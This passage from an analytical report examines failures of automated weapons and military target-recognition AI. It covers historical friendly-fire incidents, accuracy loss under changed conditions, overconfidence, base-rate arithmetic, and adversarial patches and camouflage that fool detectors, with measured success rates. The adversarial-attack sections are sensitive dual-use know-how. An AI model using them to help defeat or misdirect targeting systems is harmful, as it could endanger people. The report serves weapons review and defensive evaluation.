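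The board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with safe corridors for returning aircraft. Immediately after the second shootdown, the Air Force had imposed a stricter rule, barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, no more missiles came. In less than two weeks in 2003, the military had gone from one extreme to the other in the trade-off between preventing mistaken engagements and defending against missiles. The directive's phrase about keeping risk acceptable "while meeting mission objectives" covers this trade-off.

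Hawley credits the Army for later changes to training and oversight, and above all for accepting that the system can be wrong. But he wrote in 2017 that tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not go as planned.

### The airliner and the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, fifteen years before the Patriot shootdowns, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system automated much of the work of tracking and classifying aircraft and could also automate the firing sequence. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar.

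As Ding recounts, the official investigation found that Aegis had given the crew accurate data. The airliner was climbing, as a commercial flight would, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

Investigators attributed this mainly to human error under stress, including a tendency to fit evidence to the attack the crew expected. Ding gives more weight to the displays. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the technology, argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the mid-1970s.

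The crew may also have gotten the wrong reading by mistaking the falling distance to the airliner for a falling altitude. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway later reconstructed another possibility, in which Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number after another ship entered its own number for the plane. The old number then passed to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked for an update on that number would have received correct data about the Navy aircraft, which was descending. If Dotterway is right, calling the data accurate overstates how well the software worked, because it did not alert the crew that the number had moved.

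The Vincennes case is hard to classify in the directive's terms. The crew hit the aircraft on their screen, as they intended, so by a strict test of intention this was arguably not an unintended engagement, though it was clearly a failure in the directive's wider sense. A reviewer who asked only how often the weapon might depart from its operators' intentions could miss this kind of failure.

Earlier tests had done little to expose the problem. Three weeks after the shootdown, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that threats in the Aegis trials had come only from a predictable area, and that crews could tell a test was about to start when aircraft left the range. The report was based on interviews from before the accident. Operators who know roughly when and where an attack will come have time to read a poor display correctly.

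### Friendly fire since 2024

Many of the same faults recurred on another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, on 22 December 2024. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at an American carrier group in the Red Sea. Two US Navy F/A-18s were coming in to land on the carrier when the Gettysburg fired a missile at each. The first destroyed its target after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an account of the Navy investigation published a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

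The jets appeared as "unknown" on the Gettysburg's screens, and the crew believed they were enemy anti-ship missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing on and off, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The datalink through which ships and aircraft share positions had also degraded. Because a helicopter was landing on the ship, the crew had to reduce radar coverage until shortly before they fired. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan that day's operations. The crew did not hear or did not follow calls to cease fire.

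A person, not a machine, decided to fire. The investigators attributed the decision to the captain and called it "neither responsible nor prudent", given everything the captain could have known. They also wrote that action at multiple levels could have prevented it. The IFF fault turned out to affect ships across the fleet. A senior officer said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million on correcting problems in Aegis.

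As with the Tornado, an identification system failed, the people relying on it did not know, and a friendly aircraft's lack of reply made it seem hostile. A review that examines only the weapon may miss this fault, because part of the identification system is on another party's aircraft or in the link between that aircraft and the weapon.

Two incidents in 2026 are harder to interpret. On 2 March, local time, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests missile batteries on the ground. But people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. If they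 are right, a pilot probably fired, and the incident is weak evidence about automated weapons.

On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. In its first public explanation two days later, the military attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, Pitas and Lang (2026) reported in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*. The finding is preliminary, and Slayton (2026) noted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly. He does not identify the other aircraft or its weapon, so nobody outside the investigation can yet tell how much automation was involved.

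Such cases are still useful for comparison. People also fire on their own side when no computer is involved, and a reviewer deciding how much error to accept from an autonomous weapon needs some idea of how often crews make the same mistake.

### Two drones that may have chosen their own targets

The automated functions of air defences are disclosed, but it is often unclear whether a machine selected an attack drone's target. The two most cited examples of this uncertainty are the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone used in Libya, and Russia's V2U.

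A 2021 United Nations Security Council report described the Libyan government's use of Kargu-2 drones against supply convoys and retreating fighters. According to Just Security, the report detailed the "potential use" of autonomous weapons. The drones reportedly attacked without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that they were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes from start to finish.

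The evidence about the V2U comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which described the drone as an autonomous munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets by itself where jamming blocks radio control. Ukraine has good reason to study the drone closely, but it is at war with Russia and may not be impartial. Its description of the drone's abilities also does not show what the drone did on any particular flight.

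A missing radio link is weak evidence that a weapon acted autonomously, because an operator may have picked the target before losing contact. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition, could pursue a selected target after the connection dropped. In Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could keep adjusting their course without a signal. To someone on the ground, either weapon would have looked much like one that selected its target without an operator.

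The wreckage may not help much either. It might show that a drone carried a camera and recognition software, but the same drone can fly in several modes, and the explosion may destroy any record of which one was on. The best evidence would be the operator's orders, settings and video, but the side that fired holds all of these. The Tornado inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both militaries because the two were allies and wanted an answer, but people investigating an enemy's drone can't count on such cooperation.

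### The causes compared

Every well-investigated case had several causes. In the table, "sensing" means what the equipment detected or failed to detect, including missing IFF replies, and "classification" means the label that software or people gave the object. "Interface" covers screens, warnings and controls, "procedure" covers rules, training and planning, and "communication" covers links and messages between units. The table omits the Kargu-2 and V2U because the dispute about them is over who chose the targets, and the reports do not identify a particular target as a mistake.

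| Case | Who or what fired | Sensing | Classification | Interface | Procedure | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, Vincennes, 1988 | Crew | Radar data sound | Crew took an airliner for a fighter | No sign of climb or descent; track number possibly reassigned without an alert | Little experience of Aegis under stress | Possible mix-up of track numbers between ships |
| Tornado, Patriot, 2003 | Crew, relying on the computer's label | No IFF reply | Missile criteria too broad | No cockpit warning of the IFF fault | Training to fire early; Mode 1 codes not loaded | Weak link to headquarters |
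| F/A-18, Patriot, 2003 | Weapon in automatic mode, after an order to make launchers ready | False track from radar interference | False track labelled a ballistic missile | Readying a launcher also fired it | Launch rules broken, according to Central Command; Hawley blames training | Order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire |
| Patriot battery, F-16, 2003 | Pilot | Patriot radar locked on to a friendly jet | Pilot took the battery for an enemy one | Not established | Not established | Not established |
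| F/A-18, Gettysburg, 2024 | Crew, on the captain's decision | IFF failing; radar coverage reduced | Crew took "unknown" contacts for missiles | Watch crew unaware of the IFF fault | Little time with the carrier group; steps missed | Datalink degraded; ceasefire calls missed |
| Three F-15Es, Kuwait, 2026 | Disputed: air defences or a crewed jet | Not established | Friendly jets mistaken for enemies | Not established | Not established | Not established |
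| F-16, near Hormuz, 2026 | Another US aircraft | Not established | "Incorrect targeting" (preliminary) | Not established | Not established | Not established |

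## Why does target recognition fail in conditions it was not tested on?

The British inquiry examined the criteria Patriot's computer used to recognise missiles and found them too broad. Nobody can read the criteria of a modern target-recognition model in the same way, because training spreads them over millions of numerical weights. Reviewers therefore have to judge such a model by its test results, which hold only for the conditions tested.

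Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, gave an early public example in 2021, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental model performed well on images from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. On images from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the model was right about 25% of the time, although its scores indicated 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data. His account gives no sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also all changed at once, so the example does not show which change caused the drop in accuracy. Researchers have since separated some of these causes in controlled experiments, mostly on radar and infrared images.

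### One test score, two error rates

Engineers score a trained model on labelled images that they held back from training. These usually come from the same collection as the training images, so both sets share a distribution, P: the same places, seasons, cameras and vehicles, in the same proportions. The weapon will meet a different distribution, Q. For a model f, an image x and its true label y, there are two expected error rates:

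- error under P = the probability that f(x) ≠ y when x and y come from P;
- error under Q = the same probability when x and y come from Q.

The held-back images provide an estimate of the error rate under P, the distribution they were drawn from, and a large enough set bounds it tightly. Bounding the error rate under Q, the distribution of images on the battlefield, also requires an assumption about how far Q differs from P. In general, the two error rates can differ by as much as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. If every test image shows summer and the battlefield is under snow, that distance is 1, its maximum, and the bound allows any error rate.

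A few snowy test images would not help much if the test report gives only an average error rate. Suppose 98% of the test images show summer, where the model errs 2% of the time, and 2% show snow, where it errs 60% of the time. The average error rate is 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 3.2%. The same software would err 60% of the time in a weapon used only in snow.

### New ground and new angles

Some of the clearest measurements of this failure come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path and works at night and through cloud. Liu, Li and colleagues (*ATRNet-STAR*, 2025) used an airborne radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes and from many angles. They then trained ten models under some conditions and tested them under others, on a task where guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

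| Change between training and testing | Best accuracy of the ten models |
|---|---|
| None (random split of the same images) | 96.4% |
| Different radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Different polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Viewed from 30° above the horizontal instead of 15° | 63.2% |
| Viewed from 45° instead of 15° | 45.1% |
| Viewed from 60° instead of 15° | 21.3% |
| City, factory and woodland instead of open ground | 33.6% |
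| Vehicles facing directions absent from training | 29.0% |

Changing the radar's settings barely reduced performance, but changing the scene or the viewing angle severely reduced it for every model. A reviewer therefore needs to know which changes the testers tried, and learns little from a general assurance that a model is "robust". Even the highest figure may overstate performance. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) points out that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and that a random split puts them in both the training set and the test set.

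Shaya looked for the cause of the scene failure by retraining networks on images with parts blanked out. With the vehicle erased and only the surrounding ground left, a network still identified the vehicle type correctly 63.3% of the time. A control that showed only the position of the blank square scored 5.2%, so the position revealed little about the vehicle type. Shaya found the same problem with MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used since the 1990s. Networks score about 99% on the full images, and Shaya's still scored 73.3% when only a thin frame of ground was visible. Training favours any cue that reduces error, and in both collections the ground happened to correlate with the vehicle type.

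Background cues mislead a network in a new place. A network that Shaya trained on sandstone and bare soil scored 96.8% on held-back images from those scenes and 22.8% on images from cities, factories and woodland. Blanking out the background in training and testing raised the score on the new scenes to 30.8%, recovering only 8 of the 74 points lost. However, the blanking left a square 80 pixels wide around each vehicle, whose bounding box was typically 45 pixels wide, so roughly two thirds of the remaining picture was still ground. The vehicle's own image also changes, and Liu and colleagues show buildings and trees hiding parts of vehicles or adding their own echoes.

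Training on more radar data has not solved the problem so far. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a foundation model (a large model trained broadly, then adapted) built on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs did, and it scored 16.8% in the new scenes. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), the paper on its successor, states that the evidence does not yet establish robustness to a change of sensor, resolution or viewing geometry.

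### Heat, snow and poor video

Infrared detectors show a similar loss of accuracy. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a vehicle detector on three collections of drone imagery. They measured its mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding the vehicles, avoiding false detections and placing boxes accurately. The detector scored 63.3 on new images from the same collections, 50.8 on a similar collection from elsewhere, and 25.6 on one filmed by a drone flying much lower.

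Some test sets are harder than others, so these three figures do not isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. Keeping the test set fixed gives a better comparison. When Eker and colleagues added real infrared images from the low-flying collection to the training data, the score on that collection rose from 25.6 to 52.3. So about 27 points of the shortfall came from the lack of such images in training, and the remaining 11 points below the original 63.3 probably reflect a harder test.

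Changes inside the camera can also make recognition fail. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) examined detectors that search thermal video for small drones. The detectors missed more than half of the drones even in the kind of footage they had trained on, and even when low-confidence detections were counted. In some clips, the detector lost the target as soon as the camera automatically adjusted its contrast, although nothing in the scene had changed.

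Military imagery is scarcer than civilian imagery, and off-the-shelf detectors perform poorly on it. A European consortium that includes the arms makers Kongsberg and Rheinmetall filmed people and vehicles in France and Norway and kept the footage private, so that no public model could have trained on it. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested eight families of off-the-shelf detectors on this footage, and the best scored 29.3 out of 100. On small objects filmed from the air, none scored above 10 on a stricter version of the measure. Some of the lost points are harmless, since a detector could lose them for drawing a box that left out a tank's gun barrel. Developers of a real weapon would also train on military images, which the consortium concluded is still crucial.

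Vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with written descriptions, can sort vehicles by name without special training, but their accuracy also varies with conditions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model on 289 vehicle images cut from three videos of the war in Ukraine. It identified 81% correctly in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third, and the researchers linked the differences to video quality. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) added increasing amounts of simulated snow to pictures of 18 types of military vehicle. Averaged over all amounts, a strong model kept about 60% of its clear-weather accuracy, compared with 79% when a single solid block hid the same share of the picture. Small specks do more harm than one large obstacle because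 they disturb every part of the vehicle.

Figures from systems in service are rare. One example is Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for finding targets in imagery. According to Military Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The data are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about the current software, but the drop in accuracy in poor conditions matches the experiments.

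When a model's accuracy drops in the field, the cause is rarely clear. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that aerial detectors lose accuracy when they are used in a new region and that existing benchmarks cannot separate the reasons. A tester who changes country, season and camera together will find, as Simpson's colleagues did, that the model fails, but will not learn what to fix.

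### Objects missing from the training data

Military training sets have gaps because pictures of some objects, such as Russian or Chinese missile launchers, are hard to get from every angle and in every season. Developers of driverless cars have a much easier task because they can film as many pedestrians as they like.

Shaya simulated such a gap by training networks on images of all 40 vehicle types from one viewing angle but only 30 of them from a second, then testing the networks at the second angle. When the angles were 45° apart, accuracy on the ten missing types was 9.0%, lower than the 22.4% for networks trained without any images from the second angle. The networks misidentified 89.5% of the missing vehicles as one of the other 30 types, apparently because they had learned to classify anything seen from the second angle as one of those 30.

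On the 30 familiar types, the same networks scored 68.6%. A tester who checked only those types would have found that the networks worked tolerably at that angle. In a weapon, the dangerous version of this error is identifying an unfamiliar civilian vehicle as a familiar military one.

### Confidence that stays high

A low score would be a useful warning in such cases because the weapon could hold fire, but many models do not give one. The usual scoring method compares only the listed categories and makes their scores add up to 100%. If the internal score for "tank" is 6 and for "lorry" is 2, the model reports about 98% for "tank". The calculation has no option for "neither", so a combine harvester that looks slightly more like a tank than a lorry can get a very high score for "tank".

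A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives the example of predictions made with a confidence of 0.6, about 60% of which should be correct. Expected calibration error, the common summary measure, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Simpson's model, with 90% confidence and 25% accuracy, had a gap of about 0.65.

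The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides all the internal scores by one constant. Engineers choose the constant so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of familiar images, so it carries no information about unfamiliar ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested the correction on foundation models for satellite imagery. With cloud over the images, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. Combining several models helped somewhat. A final layer based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, with little loss of accuracy.

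*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), however, found that recent vision models stayed well calibrated on artificially degraded photographs, where older models became badly overconfident. Those tests used everyday photographs, which recent models have been trained on extensively. The satellite study shows that large gaps persist in a more specialised field, and military radar and infrared images are more specialised still. A reviewer should therefore ask for calibration results under the shifted conditions, and should not accept a figure from clean data or a general claim about newer models.

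### Can software detect that an input is unfamiliar?

Another approach adds a separate check that compares each new image with the training data and flags it if it is too different. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested this at US Navy and Air Force laboratories in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained 50 networks to recognise ten military vehicles from simulated radar images with heavy added noise, and examined four of the networks in detail. The check measured how close each new image was to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. They set the limit to reject about 1% of familiar images.

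The check caught every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise. It did much worse on the cases that matter to a weapon:

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar images from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real radar images from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

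The check often rejected simulated images that the networks classified almost perfectly, and accepted most of the real images, on which the networks made many more mistakes. Based on the published counts, the check accepted as familiar between 44% and 77% of the real images from similar angles that each network misclassified. At the steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, although that test had only 114 images of two vehicles. Rainey and colleagues concluded that this kind of check is not a good substitute for measuring whether the model is right.

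Discarding the real images that the check flagged raised the weakest network's accuracy from 69% to 76%, though this removed 30% of the images. A weapon could use such a check to reject plainly absurd inputs, but a reviewer should not treat it as proof that the remaining decisions are sound.

### Ten targets among a thousand civilian vehicles

Even a model that performs as well as it did in testing can produce mostly unintended engagements if it searches an area where civilian vehicles far outnumber valid targets. Suppose a group of munitions searches an area containing 10 valid military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. The software examines each vehicle once, and the munitions attack every vehicle it labels a target. It detects 95% of the valid vehicles, so the munitions will attack 9.5 of them on average. If the false-alarm rate, the share of civilian vehicles that the software labels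 as targets, is f, they will also attack an average of 1,000 × f civilian vehicles. The unintended share of engagements is then 1,000f / (1,000f + 9.5).

| False-alarm rate | Civilian vehicles attacked | Valid vehicles attacked | Unintended share of engagements | Vehicles labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 9.5 | About 10% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.5 | About 51% | 99.0% |
| 3% | 30 | 9.5 | About 76% | 97.0% |

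When there are a hundred civilian vehicles for every valid target, a model with a false-alarm rate of 1% labels 99% of all vehicles correctly, but more than half of its attacks hit civilian vehicles. In an area with 10 valid targets and 10 civilian vehicles, about 1% of the same model's attacks would hit civilian vehicles. Patriot crews faced the same difficulty in 2003, when friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one.

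Distribution shift can increase the unintended share of engagements through both fewer correct detections and more false alarms. If snow halved the detection rate and raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, the unintended share would climb from 10% to about 68%. Repeated looks at the same vehicle also increase the risk. A munition that circles for an hour may examine the same lorry many times, and ten independent looks at 0.1% each would give about a 1% chance of a false alarm for that lorry. The true increase would be smaller because successive looks at one vehicle are not independent. To interpret a quoted rate, a reviewer needs to know whether it is per image, per vehicle or per hour.

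Keeping the unintended share to 5% in the original box would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 2,000, and demonstrating a rate that low takes thousands of test vehicles. None of the experiments described above measured this rate. Liu and Shaya used only civilian vehicles in their large collection, and Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks and cars into a single class, so neither test could show how often a system mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Their results show how far performance can fall in a new setting, but they do not include the false-alarm rate used in the formula.

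A review therefore has to cover the place of use as well as the model. Reviewers need an estimate of how many non-targets the weapon will encounter there and which of them resemble the target. They also need the false-alarm rate on the civilian vehicles people drive in that region, measured in the season of use and from the weapon's viewing angles. Senior officials approve a weapon long before a commander chooses where to send it, so the approval would have to state the conditions it covers, such as the terrain, the viewing angles and the maximum acceptable density of civilian traffic. Officials could set these limits under Directive 3000.09, which requires them to check before development that the plan for a weapon's use accounts for risks to non-targets. The directive does not require the limits to be numerical.

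### Remedies and their limits

Training on data from the intended place of use helped most in the infrared experiments, but an army can seldom film enemy vehicles in enemy territory before a war. Eker and colleagues instead used image generators to turn ordinary colour photographs of the place into artificial infrared pictures. Training on these pictures together with greyscale copies of the photographs achieved about 60% of the gain that real infrared images had brought on the low-flying collection. However, one of the generators shifted the vehicles away from their labels and left the detector worse than before.

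Training on wider data can also improve recognition in some conditions and worsen it in others. Liezenga and colleagues retrained a detector on civilian drone footage, which raised its score on aerial views from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score on ground views from 26.9 to 18.9. Shaya found that, with the same number of training images, a model trained on three viewing angles did no better at a new angle than a model trained on one, provided the nearest training angle was equally close. Van Woerden and colleagues retrained the last layer of a model on a few military images, which raised its accuracy on clear images from 55.6% to 88.0%. Its average accuracy across all amounts of simulated snow (calculated from their figures) rose only from about 30% to 32%, so a developer who reported only the gain on clear images would mislead a reviewer.

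Abstaining when unsure is only as reliable as the signal that triggers it, and both confidence scores and checks for unfamiliar inputs can fail without warning. Shaya proposes a cruder rule that doesn't depend on these signals. The system compares its viewing angle, which is usually known, with the angles in its training data for each vehicle type, and passes the decision to an analyst when the gap is large. Designers could write similar rules for season, altitude or sensor settings. But such rules cover only differences that somebody has thought to record, and an adversary can deliberately create others. A munition out of radio contact also has no analyst to consult, so it would have to hold fire each time it abstained, giving up a possible target.

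Limits on area and time reduce the number of vehicles the weapon examines but do not change its false-alarm rate. Halving the area at random would halve the expected number of civilian vehicles attacked, but also the number of valid ones, so the share of attacks that are unintended would stay the same. An area limit helps much more when a commander draws it tightly around known targets. If the area contains 10 valid vehicles and only 20 civilian ones, a false-alarm rate of 1% makes about 2% of attacks unintended. A short time limit reduces how often the weapon re-examines the same vehicles and gives traffic less time to change. Both limits depend on an accurate, recent count of the vehicles in the area. If the 10 valid vehicles drive away before the munitions arrive, every attack there will be unintended.

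## What can an adversary do to the weapon's judgement or control?

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) challenged eight Marines to walk up to a robot and touch it without its software detecting them. The software had learned to recognise people from six days of Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, all eight reached the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him.

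Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports a story that a DARPA official told Scharre for a book on military AI. The anecdote is about early software, and Scharre warned that it did not reflect what such systems could do by 2023. But the Marines had no access to the code and needed no technical skill to deliberately create a distribution shift.

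What an adversary can do to a weapon depends on which parts of it, or of its surroundings, they can reach.

| What the adversary can reach | Examples | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Camouflage, decoys, printed patterns | The weapon misses a target or attacks the wrong object |
| The signals | Jamming, false navigation data | The weapon loses its operators or searches the wrong place |
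| Training data and supply chain | Misleading pictures, a tampered model | Every weapon with that model has the same hidden fault |
| Command link or onboard software | Intrusion, stolen access | An outsider directs or disables the weapon |

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a briefing for companies, Bastian (2025) marked eight points of attack on a diagram of a battlefield AI system. He complained that most academic work had ignored physically possible attacks and the system around the model.

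### How a small change can fool a model

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. To make an adversarial example, an attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to increase the loss. The attacker looks for the change δ that achieves:

maximum of L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss. The bound ε limits the size of the change. In one common version, no pixel may change by more than ε, so a person might see no difference.

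A simplified model shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose the score for "tank" is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, and each weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01, which is 5. In the earlier example, where the model scored 6 for "tank" and 2 for "lorry", the tank score would fall to 1 and the label would change. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.05. Real networks are more complex, but many respond to small changes enough like a weighted sum for the attack to work.

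An adversary cannot adjust each pixel in the camera of someone else's drone, so physical attacks usually rely on an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that can contain any colours but covers only part of the scene. The patch also has to work despite changes in angle, distance and light, which makes it much harder to design.

### Adversarial training and certificates

The most direct defence is adversarial training. For each training image, engineers search for the worst change within the bound, then adjust the weights so that the model labels the altered image correctly. This minimises the average of the maximum loss defined above. The method needs much more computing and often loses some accuracy on unaltered images. It mainly protects against the kind and size of change used in training, and a model that withstands known attacks may still fail against a stronger attack.

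A certificate is stronger because it covers every possible change up to a stated size. In random smoothing, software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and has the model classify them all. The most common answer wins. Suppose the winning label has a probability of at least p₁ and every other label has a probability of at most p₂. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than the radius R can then alter the winner:

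R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32. The software estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

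A radius of 0.32 is very small in physical terms. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white makes a change of size 1, about three times the radius. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each by half the black-to-white range makes a change of size 10, about 31 times the radius. Adding more noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides the details the model needs.

The guarantee does not cover decoys or disguises. The certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same for nearly identical images, not that the label is correct. If a model labels a picture of an inflatable tank "tank", a certificate for that picture guarantees only that the model will still do so after someone slightly alters the pixels. A certificate for a picture of a Marine does not extend to a picture of a cardboard box with a Marine inside. Other certificates cover any pattern within a patch of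 limited size, which is more useful against stickers, but they do not cover a net over the whole vehicle.

DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, funded research on such defences. It supported theory, defences against broad classes of attack, and public software for testing them. SABER, its successor in this field, conducts tests outdoors.

### Printed patterns seen from the air

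Outdoor results for printed patches are mixed. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a drone to film a Jeep in the Californian desert, mostly at about 120 metres. They ran four versions of a common detector on the footage and found the printed patches "entirely ineffective". Glare, dust and trees obscured the patches but also made the Jeep itself harder to detect. The researchers had not tuned any of the detectors to the site and judged some results by eye.

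*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports more success on three real cars outdoors, seen from about 40 and 60 metres. On a side street, a patch on the roof cut the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of normal. Strips laid on the ground around the car cut it to 43% in one test and 75% in another. In a car park, roof patches cut it to between 21% and 75%. These are ratios of confidence scores, not the share of cars missed. If the detector normally scored a car at 0.9 and needed 0.5 to register a detection, a ratio of 34% would lower the average score to about 0.31, which is too low to register, while a ratio of 75% would leave it at about 0.68, which is high enough.

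The attackers in this experiment also had the advantage of full knowledge of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3. The table of outdoor results cites a 2022 paper, so the measurements may be older than they look.

Some of the patch's effect probably came from covering the roof, whatever the pattern. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the detector scored 56 out of 100 on clean images, 6 with the optimised roof patch and 20 with a random pattern of the same size. The random pattern therefore lowered the score by almost three quarters as much as the optimised patch. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found a similar result with four detectors in simulation. Optimised printable decals made the detectors miss 3% to 7% of the vehicles they had detected before, and unoptimised decals of the same size had between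 half and nine tenths of that effect.

Shrestha and colleagues had more success against software that outlines vehicles pixel by pixel, but only at low altitude. From nearly overhead, their decal succeeded against one such model 69% of the time at 19 to 30 metres and 4% of the time at 50 to 63 metres. A pattern made for a single picture could make the software miss almost half of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the pattern covered, but this fell to about 7% for a pattern that had to work on many vehicles, heights and positions. A successful attack on one image is therefore poor evidence that a sticker would work if an army issued it to all its lorries.

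They then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed these indoors and on a driveway, at distances that imitated flight at about 21 to 49 metres. None of the 21 attempts fooled the detector. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13% (at 95% confidence), so the result is consistent with the 12% seen in simulation. One attempt did succeed at closer range. Tests described as real-world fairly often use toys. For example, those in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale cars.

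Patterned clothing has produced higher success rates. In *AdvTiles* (2026), the clothing hid pedestrians from a detector indoors and outdoors, and succeeded more than 90% of the time at most angles around the wearer. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing to hide people from drones. In digital tests it succeeded 93% of the time against the detector they had designed it on and 40% of the time against YOLOv3, which they had not designed it on. They also used a drone to film a person wearing the printed clothes, and report that the pattern still worked. But the views used in the design were only 2 to 18 degrees above horizontal, so the results may not carry over to a munition whose camera points steeply down.

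There is less evidence on defended models. Both Shrestha and colleagues and Woo and Lee list defences, such as software that finds a patch and paints over it, but tested none. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that some defences may have more trouble finding printable patterns, which contain less fine detail than digital ones. A developer who says a defence solves the problem for an aerial weapon should therefore have to show test results from the air.

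### False positions and lost links

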